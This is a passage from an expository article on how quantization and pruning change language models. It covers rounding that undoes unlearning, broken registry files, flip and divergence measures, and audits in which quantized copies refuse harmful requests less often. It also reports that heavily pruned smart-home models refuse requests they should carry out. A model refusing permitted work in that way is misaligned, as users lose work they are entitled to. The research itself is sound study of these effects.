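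The best response seems to be that Q(A) is a *version of* A, not the same model as A. One thing can be a version of two others without making them identical, just as two different drafts of a novel can have the same one-page summary. This view also fits the fact that one original has many quantized versions. It leaves open how good a version has to be to deserve the original's name.

### When rounding brings back forgotten text

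Developers sometimes need to remove private or copyrighted text from a model. Training a new model without that text is expensive, so they use *unlearning*, which is further training that makes the model less likely to reproduce the text. Most methods also train the model on other text to preserve its general abilities.

*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding the weights can undo unlearning. With unlearning methods that tried to preserve general abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after 4-bit quantization. Results after 8-bit quantization were close to those at full precision. Using GPTQ or AWQ didn't prevent the knowledge from returning, perhaps because their sample text was general and unrelated to the text to be forgotten.

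One of the methods was meant to make a model forget a set of BBC news articles. These are its scores for reproducing the articles word for word:

| Model | Full precision | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 34.2 |
| After unlearning | 0.3 | 33.2 |
| Trained without the articles | 20.8 | 18.5 |

After quantization, the unlearned model scores almost the same as the quantized original.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by the fact that rounding maps many different values to the same one. Unlearning changes the weights very little, because larger changes would damage the model's other abilities, so most weights round to the same value before and after unlearning. If the largest weight is 200, for example, the rounding intervals are 25 wide with 4 bits but about 1.56 wide with 8, so a small change is much more likely to alter the rounded value at 8 bits.

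This can't be the full explanation, because small changes to many weights don't all vanish in rounding. Suppose every weight rises by 0.01 on a grid with step 0.25. If the weights are evenly spread, about 4% of them cross a rounding boundary and jump by 0.25, and the rest don't change. The average change is still 0.01. Yuan and Yuan (2026) argue in *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* that, for this reason, small changes spread over many weights normally survive quantization.

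They trace the problem to an earlier rounding step in the unlearning software. Widely used programs store the weights in BFloat16 after every training step. Near 0.01, neighboring BFloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so if a step adds 0.00001 to such a weight, rounding returns it to its old value. Near 0.001, the gap is only about 0.000008, so the same step can move the weight. In the software for the two most widely used unlearning benchmarks, this rounding froze 83 to 95% of the weights. The weights that did move were mostly close to zero, where a coarse 4-bit grid rounds nearly all of them to zero or a value near it.

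To test this, Yuan and Yuan changed only the rounding after each training step, making the software round up or down at random with probabilities chosen so that the result was correct on average. The word-for-word score after one kind of 4-bit quantization fell from 30.2 to 0.09. That comparison overstates the effect, because the models had been trained well past the point of ordinary forgetting. In runs that stopped earlier, quantization raised the score by about 25 points with the usual rounding and by about 2 with random rounding. That is still strong evidence, although the size of the weight changes also mattered.

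Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, that the model forgets only within a narrow region of weight space, and that rounding pushes the weights out of that region. This may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't explain why the model ends up so close to the quantized original. In the news example, quantization also improved the unlearned model's score on text it was supposed to remember from 38.6 to 48.2, the same score as the quantized original. A push in an arbitrary direction would be unlikely to produce that match.

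Their remedy, a form of quantization-aware training, rounds the most sensitive weights while the model is learning to forget. For the method in the table, it lowered the 4-bit score from 33.2 to 21.8, close to the score of a model trained without the articles. Other methods also withstand quantization fairly well. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) scored 5.79 on the news articles after 4-bit quantization, and *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes training small added matrices instead of all the weights.

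Rounding doesn't always undo unlearning, but unlearning that works well at full precision may not survive it. Of the seven methods in *DurableUn* (2026), the one that forgot best at full precision also showed the strongest recovery at 4 bits. Low scores after quantization can also be misleading. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) point out in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* that rounding can make a model write worse, which lowers its score even if it still has the knowledge.

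The original and the unlearned model are a real example of A and B, except that their quantized versions are very similar but probably not identical. Yuan and Yuan prove that a block's quantized version stays the same if its largest weight doesn't change and every weight that changes stays in the interval that rounds to zero. In a test with a model of about one billion parameters and a simple 4-bit format, this condition guaranteed a match for only about 18 to 25% of the blocks.

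Even so, the case counts against two of the responses to the many-to-one argument. It would be absurd to treat the original and the unlearned model as one model because their quantized versions nearly coincide, when the purpose of unlearning was to make them differ. The lineage response is correct that the quantized file came from the unlearned model, but a publisher who relied on that would be distributing the articles again. The file can accurately be called "a version of the unlearned model", as long as nobody assumes that a version keeps every property of the model it came from.

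### Seven broken files in a public registry

Patodiya's audit, mentioned earlier, also shows how badly a quantized version can fail. In August 2026, Patodiya tested 305 files of up to 8 gigabytes each from the official library of Ollama, a program for running models locally. The files covered 15 families of models that can write code. Patodiya first tested each model on 15 easy programming tasks, then ran the full set of 164 on those that solved at most two even though less compressed versions of the same model did well.

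Seven files (2.3%) were non-functional. Six solved none of the 164 tasks, and the seventh solved six. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit versions of models with at most 4 billion parameters, and they made up about 15% of such files. They didn't crash or display a warning. When asked for a function that returns the length of a string, a 2-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B produced incoherent text that ended in "program program program". A 3-bit version wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what the function would do, but no function body.

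Five of the seven failing files were exactly what the recipe produces, which suggests that nothing went wrong when Ollama made them. Four were the Qwen2.5-Coder-3B files that, as described earlier, matched Patodiya's uncalibrated rebuilds tensor for tensor. The fifth, a version of phi3.5, also matched its uncalibrated rebuild once Patodiya had set 32 tensors to an older default format. Patodiya did not rebuild the other two, which were versions of Llama 3.2 1B, so the cause of their failure is unknown.

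Patodiya quantized Qwen2.5-Coder-3B again, this time with an importance matrix, keeping the original weights, the software and each tensor's number format the same. The table shows how many of the 164 tasks each version solved. The digit in a format's name is its approximate number of bits, and S, M and L stand for small, medium and large.

| Format | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
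| q2_K | 0 | 106–113 |
| q3_K_S | 0 | 13–30 |
| q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 |
| q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 |

The range for q3_K_S includes another publisher's calibrated file. The registry's 4-bit version solved 132 tasks, so calibration only partly restored performance in three of the four formats. Oddly, the calibrated 2-bit version did better than the 3-bit ones, and Patodiya has not found out why. For phi3.5, an importance matrix raised the score from 21 to 37 in a slightly larger format.

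The smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B still worked when quantized with the same recipe without calibration, solving 13 to 15 of the 15 easy tasks. The number of bits and the recipe therefore don't predict whether a quantized model will work. The count of seven covers only Python programming and one registry, and it leaves out models that did badly in every format. However, Patodiya sampled 66 of the files that had passed the first test, and none was non-functional.

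The audit shows that judging a quantized model by its recipe can give a different result from judging it by its function. The registry's 2-bit file and Patodiya's uncalibrated rebuild follow the same recipe, and by that standard both are faithful quantizations of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, but neither functions anything like the original. The calibrated version departs from the registry's recipe but does far more of what the original can do. In Angius and Primiero's terms, whether the registry's file is correct depends on whether the specification is the recipe, which it follows exactly, or the original's behavior, which it fails to reproduce.

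Patodiya mixed up these standards in the first version of the study. After finding that another publisher's calibrated files worked and the registry's did not, Patodiya concluded that the registry's conversions were defective. Comparing the registry's files with rebuilds from the same recipe corrected the mistake.

The practical lesson for users is to test the particular file. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of whether small quantized models can still define rare words, also found that unusable 2-bit files can ship without any warning. It suggests checking a file's perplexity or its knowledge of 100 common words. Patodiya recommends that registries test every low-bit file before publishing it, and record the recipe and any calibration data with the result.

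## How far a quantized copy's behavior departs from the original

Broken files like the ones Patodiya found are easy to recognize once someone tests them. Most quantized copies work, and many score about as well as the original. But two models can get the same score by answering different questions correctly, so equal scores don't show that a copy behaves like the original.

### Equal scores, different answers

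Suppose a model and its quantized copy each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, as follows:

| | Copy right | Copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 74 | 6 |
| Original wrong | 6 | 14 |

On 12 questions, one version is right and the other is wrong. Each of these is called a *flip*. If both versions score 80 out of 100, they could have between 0 and 40 flips. Flips don't include the 14 questions that both versions get wrong, even if their wrong answers differ.

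Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) introduced flips as a way to evaluate compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found that some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, even when the original and compressed models had similar accuracy. Felicio (2026) notes in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that Xu and others had used a similar idea in 2021, when they measured how often compressed versions of BERT, an older language model, kept the original's answers.

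*Accuracy is Not All You Need* separates measures of capability, such as accuracy and perplexity, from measures of distance from the original, such as flips. Distance is more relevant to whether a copy is the same model, because a copy that improved would still have changed.

In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) compared a 4-bit copy of Teuken-7B with the original on 1,838 questions about everyday physical reasoning. The copy scored 68.7% and the original scored 68.9%, but about 89 answers had flipped.

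Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *The Illusion of Equivalency*. Vicuna-7B and its 6-bit copy both scored 52% on a test of what pronouns refer to, but they were both right on only 29.4% of the questions, so about 45% of the answers flipped. Each question has two options, so 52% is close to guessing, and two independent guessers with that score would both be right 27% of the time. The flips therefore probably have more to do with the test than with rounding.

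Some of Rababah and colleagues' other results are also hard to interpret. On a science test, Llama-3.2-3B fell from 74.1% to 62.8% at 8 bits, then barely changed between 8 and 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits normally has a tiny effect, so something else probably differed between the tests of the original and the copies. They also count a question as a flip unless both versions get it right, so questions that both get wrong count as flips. This gives a flip rate of 31.8% for one copy of Mistral-7B, but their own scores imply 15.4%.

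### Comparing probabilities

Flips require questions with right answers. To compare two models on ordinary text, one can give both the same text and check at every position whether they have the same most probable next token. The share of positions where they do is their *top-token agreement*. (Felicio calls a changed top token a "flip" too, but here the word refers only to answers.)

Other measures use all the probabilities. If the original gives each possible next token a probability p and the copy gives it q, then the *KL divergence* and the *total variation* are

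KL = Σ p ln(p/q), TV = ½ Σ |p − q|.

The KL divergence and the total variation distance between the original's and the copy's next-token probabilities are both zero if the probabilities are identical. Suppose the original gives three tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the copy gives them (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The KL divergence is about 0.022, the total variation is 0.1, and the most likely token has changed. At another position, the original gives (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and the copy gives (0.8, 0.15, 0.05). The total variation is again 0.1 and the KL divergence is about 0.051, more than twice as large, but the most likely token is the same.

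Felicio compared 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 open models (1 to 72 billion parameters) with the originals. The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation. Their ratio had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies, so a total variation of 0.05 usually means that about 5% of the top tokens changed. In a later test on computer code, the ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight of the models and 0.91 for a model from outside the original group.

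KL divergence is harder to convert into changed tokens because the two are not proportional. A small disturbance of size ε changes the gap between the two leading tokens in proportion to ε but raises the KL divergence in proportion to ε². The number of changed top tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of the divergence, so halving the divergence prevents only about 30% of the changes.

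The share of top tokens that change at a given KL divergence also depends on the model and the text. Felicio's figures imply that 1.3% to 5.7% of top tokens change at an average divergence of 0.01. One reason for the range is that the same average can come from different distributions of divergence across tokens. If 99 tokens have a divergence of zero and one has a divergence of 1, the average is 0.01, but at most one top token has changed. If all 100 tokens have a divergence of 0.01, the average is the same, but more top tokens can change. Solutions to math problems resemble the first case, because the model is nearly certain of most tokens, while ordinary prose is closer to the second.

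Comparing KL divergence figures from different reports is risky. When Felicio compared pairs of quantized copies across models and texts, the copy with the smaller KL divergence had more changed tokens in about 11% of pairs, but this happened in only 0.2% of pairs with the same original and text.

### Closer to the original, but not better

People who choose between quantized files often prefer the one with the lowest KL divergence. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether lower divergence predicts better scores in coding, mathematics, tool use and following instructions, using 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all versions of each model, higher divergence went with lower scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations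 were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

Their explanation is that divergence mostly reflects how many answers flip, while the score depends on whether the flips are gains or losses. In the 100-question example, the copy gained 6 correct answers and lost 6. With 9 gains and 3 losses, it would have had the same number of flips but scored 86. In badly damaged copies, most flips are losses, so divergence predicts quality.

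The result for close copies is partly circular, because Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoff for "close" so that the correlation among those copies was not significant. They also selected the versions that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But selecting versions with nearly equal scores weakens any correlation with score, and each group had only about 20 members. All four researchers are affiliated with ByteShape, a company that made at least one of the tested versions. The basic point about gains and losses still holds because it is arithmetic, and it means that a low divergence is evidence of similarity rather than quality.

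### When the measured divergence is wrong

A KL divergence can't be negative, but software sometimes reports negative values for very similar models because of rounding errors. Suppose the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the copy gives them 0.501 and 0.499. The two terms in the divergence are about −0.000999 and +0.001001, which add up to about 0.000002. A rounding error of slightly more than 0.2% in either term can therefore make the result negative.

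*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements on two 8-bit copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In 16-bit arithmetic, the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, understated the average divergence from the original by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It gave negative values for 30.2% and 12.3% of the tokens. With one averaging option, it returned exactly zero for both copies, which would mean they gave the same probabilities as the original.

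Replacing negative values with zero, as is usually advised, hides the error without fixing it, and many of the wrong values are positive. Using a more accurate function is not enough if the probabilities have already been rounded. Yang and colleagues solved the problem by computing the divergence from the model's scores before softmax turns them into probabilities. The error matters most for the copies with the strongest case for counting as the same model as the original, since their true divergences are the smallest.

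### Does rounding make a model refuse less?

Some behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, matter more than others. Developers train chat models to refuse these requests, and people tend to think of this as part of a model's character. A quantized copy that refuses them less often could be unsafe even if its test scores are unchanged.

Kaya (2026, *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*) compared three chat models with their quantized copies in two test settings. In one setting, the share of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 18.0% to 24.2% at 4 bits, according to an AI judge. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. In the other setting, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of harmful requests, down from 45.0%. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like harmful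 ones, so it was no better at telling them apart. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either setting.

Such changes may occur because any disturbance of this size pushes a given model's refusal rate in the same direction, or the direction may depend on the particular rounding errors. Kaya tested this by adding different errors of the same size to the original weights. In the block of four weights from the previous section, rounding turned (0.30, −0.82, 1.75, 0.11) into (0.25, −0.75, 1.75, 0), so the errors were (−0.05, 0.07, 0, −0.11).

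- Reversing the signs of the errors gives the weights (0.35, −0.89, 1.75, 0.22).
- Shuffling the errors could give (0.37, −0.93, 1.70, 0.11).

Kaya made one copy of each model with reversed errors, three with shuffled errors and three with random noise. The table shows the change from the original in percentage points:

| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, harmful replies | Llama-3.2-3B, compliance |
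|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same error with signs reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled or random, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |

Reversing the errors seems to reverse the effect. Neither reversed copy differed significantly from the original, but both differed clearly from the real 4-bit copy. When Kaya scaled the error from half to twice its real size, the effect grew almost in proportion. At half size, Llama's compliance had already fallen by 5.8 points, but its probabilities for ordinary text had hardly changed, so a perplexity check would probably have missed the drop.

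These results count against the idea that any disturbance to the weights makes the two models refuse less, or more. Random errors may still affect compliance, though. The six shuffled and random copies of Llama ranged from 7.3 points less compliant to 6.5 points more, and the three shuffled ones averaged almost half the effect of the real rounding errors. With so few copies, it is hard to tell whether real rounding errors differ from random ones in their effect or whether Llama's just happened to have a large effect.

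Kaya also found that copies' replies can change a great deal without any clear change in their refusal rate. Only 7% to 35% of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the original's word for word. The judge's verdict changed for 3% to 10% of the requests, but the changes in the two directions roughly canceled out. Running the same weights again in the same setup gave identical text, so the differences came from the rounding.

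### Why safety audits disagree

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found much larger drops in refusal in an audit of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. Seven of the eleven copies made with AWQ or GPTQ refused harmful requests 12 to 68 percentage points less often than their originals, while a standard measure of output quality fell by less than 2 points or rose. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points. Rounding alone is unlikely to cause such an improvement, so something else about how that copy was built or run may have contributed.

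Other audits reached different conclusions. According to Kaya's review, Prasad and Pal found that some quantized models refuse more, and Kharinaev and others found no method that was consistently the safest in their audit of 66 quantized models.

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested quantized copies of Llama-3.2-3B and got nearly opposite results. In Kadadekar's audit, the AWQ copy's refusal rate was 23 percentage points lower than the original's, and the GPTQ copy's was 21 points lower. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy complied with harmful requests 5 points less often than the original. The two studies used different requests and probably different quantized files. Kaya suggests that audits of the same model can disagree because each file has its own rounding errors.

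Neither Kadadekar's audit nor Kaya's tests found a substantial change in refusal with Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format from llama.cpp. In Kadadekar's audit, an AI judge found changes of less than 3 points for all of llama.cpp's formats from 4 to 8 bits. The number of bits doesn't explain this, because in Kaya's tests a copy of Qwen2.5-3B in another format with the same number of bits per weight produced more harmful replies.

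Rounding the activations as well as the weights is riskier. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) reduced both to 4 bits in Llama-3.1-8B and gave the model a multiple-choice test about safety. Its score fell from 62.6% to between 36.6% and 60.1%, depending on the quantization method. But the test measures whether a model can pick the safe answer, not whether it refuses requests. The methods with the lowest scores also damaged the model in general. Plain rounding, for example, raised its perplexity from 7 to 118.

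### Bias, values and personality

Flips also occur in tests of social bias. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen studied 50 quantized models and found that up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased while the overall bias score stayed the same. Uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones. This fits the pattern for top tokens, which a small disturbance can change only when the leading candidates have close scores.

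Bias and refusal are only a small part of what people mean by a model's values or personality. These results don't show whether a quantized copy would describe its values as the original does, or whether users would notice a different personality. One could test this by giving both versions the same questionnaires and comparing individual answers as well as averages, since the averages could again hide changes that cancel out.

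### Typical changes at each bit width

Qamar and colleagues tested five models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters, and their figures are the most useful for comparing bit widths. The table gives the range across all five on a test of general knowledge and a test of everyday physical reasoning. The "mixed" 4-bit format uses more bits for sensitive parts of the network, while the "uniform" format treats all parts alike.

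| Format | Flipped answers | Change in score (points) | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 0.3–2.0% | −0.3 to +0.8 | 0.01–0.05 |
| 6-bit | 0.8–3.5% | −0.8 to +0.4 | 0.01–0.09 |
| 4-bit, mixed | 2.5–5.4% | −1.2 to +0.3 | 0.01–0.14 |
| 4-bit, uniform | 2.9–6.3% | −1.9 to 0 | 0.03–0.56 |
| 2-bit | 6.9–17.0% | −7.6 to −0.9 | 0.06–0.59 |

An 8-bit copy usually gives the same answers to multiple-choice questions, although it often words longer replies differently. At 4 bits, a few answers in a hundred change but the score barely moves, while at 2 bits the score usually falls noticeably too. These are rough guides, because the effect also depends on the quantization method. Felicio found that plain rounding to 2 bits changed 94% to 100% of the top tokens.

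The results also depend heavily on the test. On a set of yes-or-no questions, a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B flipped 72% of its answers, and its score rose from 44.3% to 62.2%, exactly the score for answering "yes" every time. On the same questions, Gemma-2B had no flips at any bit width because the original and all its copies always answered "yes".

Different measures can give very different results for the same copy. On a test of causal reasoning, 78% of the answers flipped in a uniform 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, but its total variation from the original was only 0.03. Qamar and colleagues scored complete answers but measured total variation only for the first token after the question. A tiny shift could also have flipped an answer if the original gave two answers almost the same probability.

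Two copies can be about equally far from the original by two different measures and still differ greatly in ability. Felicio compared two methods of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B that produced the same KL divergence and nearly the same number of changed top tokens. One lowered the model's score on math problems by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. If "the same model" means "within a certain KL divergence of the original", then either both copies qualify or neither does, but someone who uses the model for mathematics would hardly treat them as interchangeable.

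## Pruning, lossy compression and the limits of "close enough"

Quantization changes most weights slightly, while *pruning* sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. Engineers use both to save memory and computing time. Quantization stops at some minimum number of bits, but pruning can continue until nothing is left, so it is a good way to test how much a model can change and still be "close enough" to the original.

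### Choosing what to remove

The simplest pruning rule is to remove the weights closest to zero. In the small network (2, −1, 1, 3, 4, 5), these are −1 and 1. Setting the −1 to zero raises the output for the input (1, 1) from 24 to 28. The list still has six numbers and fits the same architecture.

Size is a poor guide if some inputs are much larger than others. Suppose a unit computes 2x1 − x2, and in two sample inputs x1 is 0.1 and 0.2 while x2 is 3 and 4. Deleting the 2 changes the unit's sum by 0.2 and 0.4, but deleting the −1 changes it by 3 and 4. A popular method called Wanda therefore ranks each weight w by

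w² × Σx²,

where the sum runs over the sample values of the input that w multiplies. The 2 scores 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and the −1 scores 1 × 25 = 25, so Wanda would delete the 2 first. Another method, SparseGPT, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the deleted ones.

*QK-Wanda* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) points out that Wanda's score is the exact squared error from deleting one weight, but the errors from several deletions generally don't add up. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal. A unit that computes 0.5x1 − 0.5x2 then always outputs zero. Deleting either weight alone changes its output, but deleting both does not. If the unit instead computes 0.5x1 + 0.5x2, deleting both weights causes four times the squared error of deleting one.

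Ranking weights by size also depends on their scale, which can differ between equivalent networks. Rescaling h1 turns the small network into (4, −2, 1, 3, 2, 5) or (1, −0.5, 1, 3, 8, 5), both of which still give 24 for (1, 1). Deleting the smallest weight from each makes the first give 19 and the second 28. Ilin and Richtárik avoid this problem for query and key weights by scoring each weight by its effect on the products of queries and keys. When they removed 80% of these weights from Llama 2 70B, perplexity was 20.3% lower than with Wanda. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, their method gave a much higher perplexity than Wanda, even though it changed the products less.

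*Structured pruning* removes whole attention heads, neurons or layers. This leaves smaller matrices that ordinary software can use directly, but it changes the architecture. A transformer still runs without one of its layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream, which can pass straight to the next layer. Testing every possible selection of parts to remove would take too long, so engineers estimate the damage instead. Ye and Zhang (2026) prove in *PruneShift* that such estimates can rank the options almost perfectly and still lead to a bad choice, if their only error is to rank a much worse runner-up above the best option.

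*Low-rank compression* keeps all the parts but replaces a large matrix with the product of two thin ones. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries. Replacing it with the product of a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix and a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix halves that to about 8.4 million. One can find the two factors by computing the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, described earlier, and keeping only the 1,024 largest entries of S. Their product equals the original matrix only if the other entries of S are zero, which they usually aren't in trained networks. Some versions of the method use sample activations to choose the factors, much as calibrated quantization does.

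### Neurons that never fire

Removing a neuron doesn't change the function a network computes if the neuron's output is always zero. For example, if x1 and x2 are never negative, ReLU(−x1 − x2 − 1) is always zero. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) deletes such neurons to make networks easier to analyze. It also replaces groups of ReLU neurons that are always active with smaller groups, because an always-active neuron is a linear sum.

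It is hard to establish that a neuron never fires. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (2021) explains that exact compression has to account for every valid input, so a sample is not enough. For language models, people usually have only samples. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) used more than 20 million tokens to look for dead neurons in Meta's OPT models, but a neuron that responds only to some very rare word could stay inactive for all of them.

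Still, different samples can largely agree on which neurons are dead. *Aurora* (2026) found many dead neurons in the early layers of the language model Rnj-1, and more than 99% of them were dead on all the datasets tested, which included code, mathematics and ordinary text. The paper counted neurons as dead if they fell below certain thresholds. Smooth activation functions such as GELU give tiny values where ReLU gives zero, so removing dead neurons from a network that uses them usually preserves its output only approximately.

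Removing a silent neuron can also affect later training. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) found that a neuron silent for a whole batch of 8,192 tokens very early in training may become active again. Somewhat later in training, silence is strong evidence that the neuron will stay silent.

### Which examples suffer

Most pruning removes weights that affect the model's output. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) examined which classes and images pruning affects. They trained 30 image classifiers at each level of pruning and 30 without pruning, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted a class as affected if the change in its accuracy differed significantly from the change in overall accuracy. They counted an image as changed if the pruned networks' most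 common label for it differed from the unpruned networks' most common label.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Affected classes | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for light pruning may be mostly noise. At the 5% significance level used, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes count as affected, though it can't explain 637. Storing the weights in 16 bits, which hardly changed the accuracy, gave 58 affected classes and 2,019 changed images. The pruned networks were also trained separately rather than copied from the unpruned ones, and separately trained networks disagree even without pruning.

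The changed images were difficult. Unpruned networks classified 39.81% of them correctly, compared with 76.75% of all images. In a survey, 85 people judged that 59% of the changed images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others. They also judged that 44% of the changed images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning hurts performance on infrequent cases, though the survey is more direct evidence about difficult images than about rare ones.

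They also conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but they base this on an unfair comparison between 8-bit weights and 90% pruning. Their 8-bit method with the same accuracy as 30% pruning (76.46%) affected 119 classes, while the pruning affected 68. A comparison at equal file size is more informative. *Sirius-Tiamat* (Khan and Tiwari, 2026) compressed Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among given options, to 600 mebibytes. The best rounding method changed 1.5% of its decisions, and deleting the best selection of layers changed 11.9%.

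### What pruned language models lose

A pruned language model can still pick the right answer from a list when it can no longer write that answer itself. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) used the pruning method Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B. Its accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 percentage points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Among questions that the original model had answered correctly both in writing and as multiple choice, the pruned model could pick the right option but not write the answer for 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

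In these cases the first token of the right answer typically fell from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking. On a smaller set of questions, always choosing the most probable token gave the right answer 46.9% of the time before pruning and 37.8% after it. But the right answer appeared among ten randomly sampled replies almost as often after pruning (56.3%) as before (57.0%). Adding one worked example to the prompt shrank the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 to 5.5 points. Much of the knowledge that seems lost is therefore still there, and how much the model seems to have changed depends on how one tests it.

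Pruning can also make models that write out long chains of reasoning lose the ability to stop. In *To Reason but Not to Stop*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested pruned reasoning models on mathematics problems that the originals had solved. A 7-billion-parameter model never finished on 3.8% of the problems when 50% of its weights were removed, and on 16.8% when 60% were removed. The share of problems with a wrong final answer hardly changed (4.5% and 5.4%). In 41.4% of the unfinished attempts at 60%, the model had already written the right answer, typically after about an eighth of the text, but kept going, often in loops.

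When Nguyen and colleagues fed the original model's reasoning to the pruned model, the pruned model assigned a probability above 0.92 to the end-of-reasoning marker at the right place. At 70% pruning, that probability fell to about 0.04, so heavier pruning also damages the stopping signal.

Pruning can also remove behavior people may not want. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) found that deleting redundant attention heads made models reproduce much less of their training text word for word, while their scores stayed about the same on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Quantization, by contrast, could restore text that a model had been trained to forget.

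Heavier pruning can change how a model responds to requests. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) tested models that turn spoken requests into commands for household devices. Pruning by 10% reduced accuracy by less than 0.6% in seven of eight combinations of model and method, but heavy pruning made some models refuse requests they should have carried out. Two of these models correctly declined 86.8% and 99.9% of impossible requests, so testing only impossible requests would have missed the problem.

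*GPTailor* (2025) reports that removing about a quarter of Llama 3 8B by cutting layers lowered its average score on 14 tests from 57.65 to 38.12. But on one test of what pronouns refer to, the score rose from 36.54% to 63.46%. The two scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the original model always gave one of two answers and the pruned model always gave the other.

### Looking for weights that take less space

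*Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) measures how much space one can save while keeping a model's function exactly the same, and how much while letting it change slightly. The study kept the architecture, number format and compression program fixed, and searched for weights that the program could compress into fewer bytes.

Function-preserving transformations can help because compression programs exploit repetition. Suppose a network multiplies its input by the matrix A and then by B, where

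A = [2 4; 4 8] and B = [½ ¼; 1 ½].

The semicolons separate rows. Dividing the rows of A by 2 and 4 and multiplying the columns of B by the same factors gives

A′ = [1 2; 1 2] and B′ = [1 1; 2 2].

The product is the same, but the eight numbers now take two different values instead of six. In real models, Koike-Akino reordered hidden units and attention heads, rescaled units by powers of two, and changed the basis of values and outputs. A transformation counted as exact only if the stored weights gave precisely the same outputs as before on test inputs.

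For SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 135 million parameters, the exact search saved 14,416 bytes out of 208.5 million, or about 0.007%. Optimizing each part of the model separately appeared to save 67,971 bytes, but the saving fell to 6,194 bytes when the program compressed the whole model at once. For the 360-million-parameter version, the exact search saved 14,205 bytes. A model has an astronomical number of exactly equivalent forms, but choosing among them saved almost no space in these searches.

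Koike-Akino then allowed small changes to the function. For each matrix, the search could drop up to four of the lowest bits of every weight, or shrink the weights slightly so that up to 0.5% became zero. Dropping one bit turns both 1.2421875 and 1.2578125 into 1.25. The search accepted a change only if the compressed model got smaller and the average KL divergence from the original stayed below a set limit on 8,192 tokens of sample text. It always compared against the original model, not the result of the previous change.

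These are some results for the 360-million-parameter model, with the divergence measured on text that the search had not used:

| Space saved | KL divergence | Increase in perplexity on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| 11.72% | 0.0029 | −0.27% |
| 20.56% | 0.0049 | +3.59% |
| 23.34% | 0.0075 | +2.35% |
| 23.41% | 0.0089 | +5.02% |

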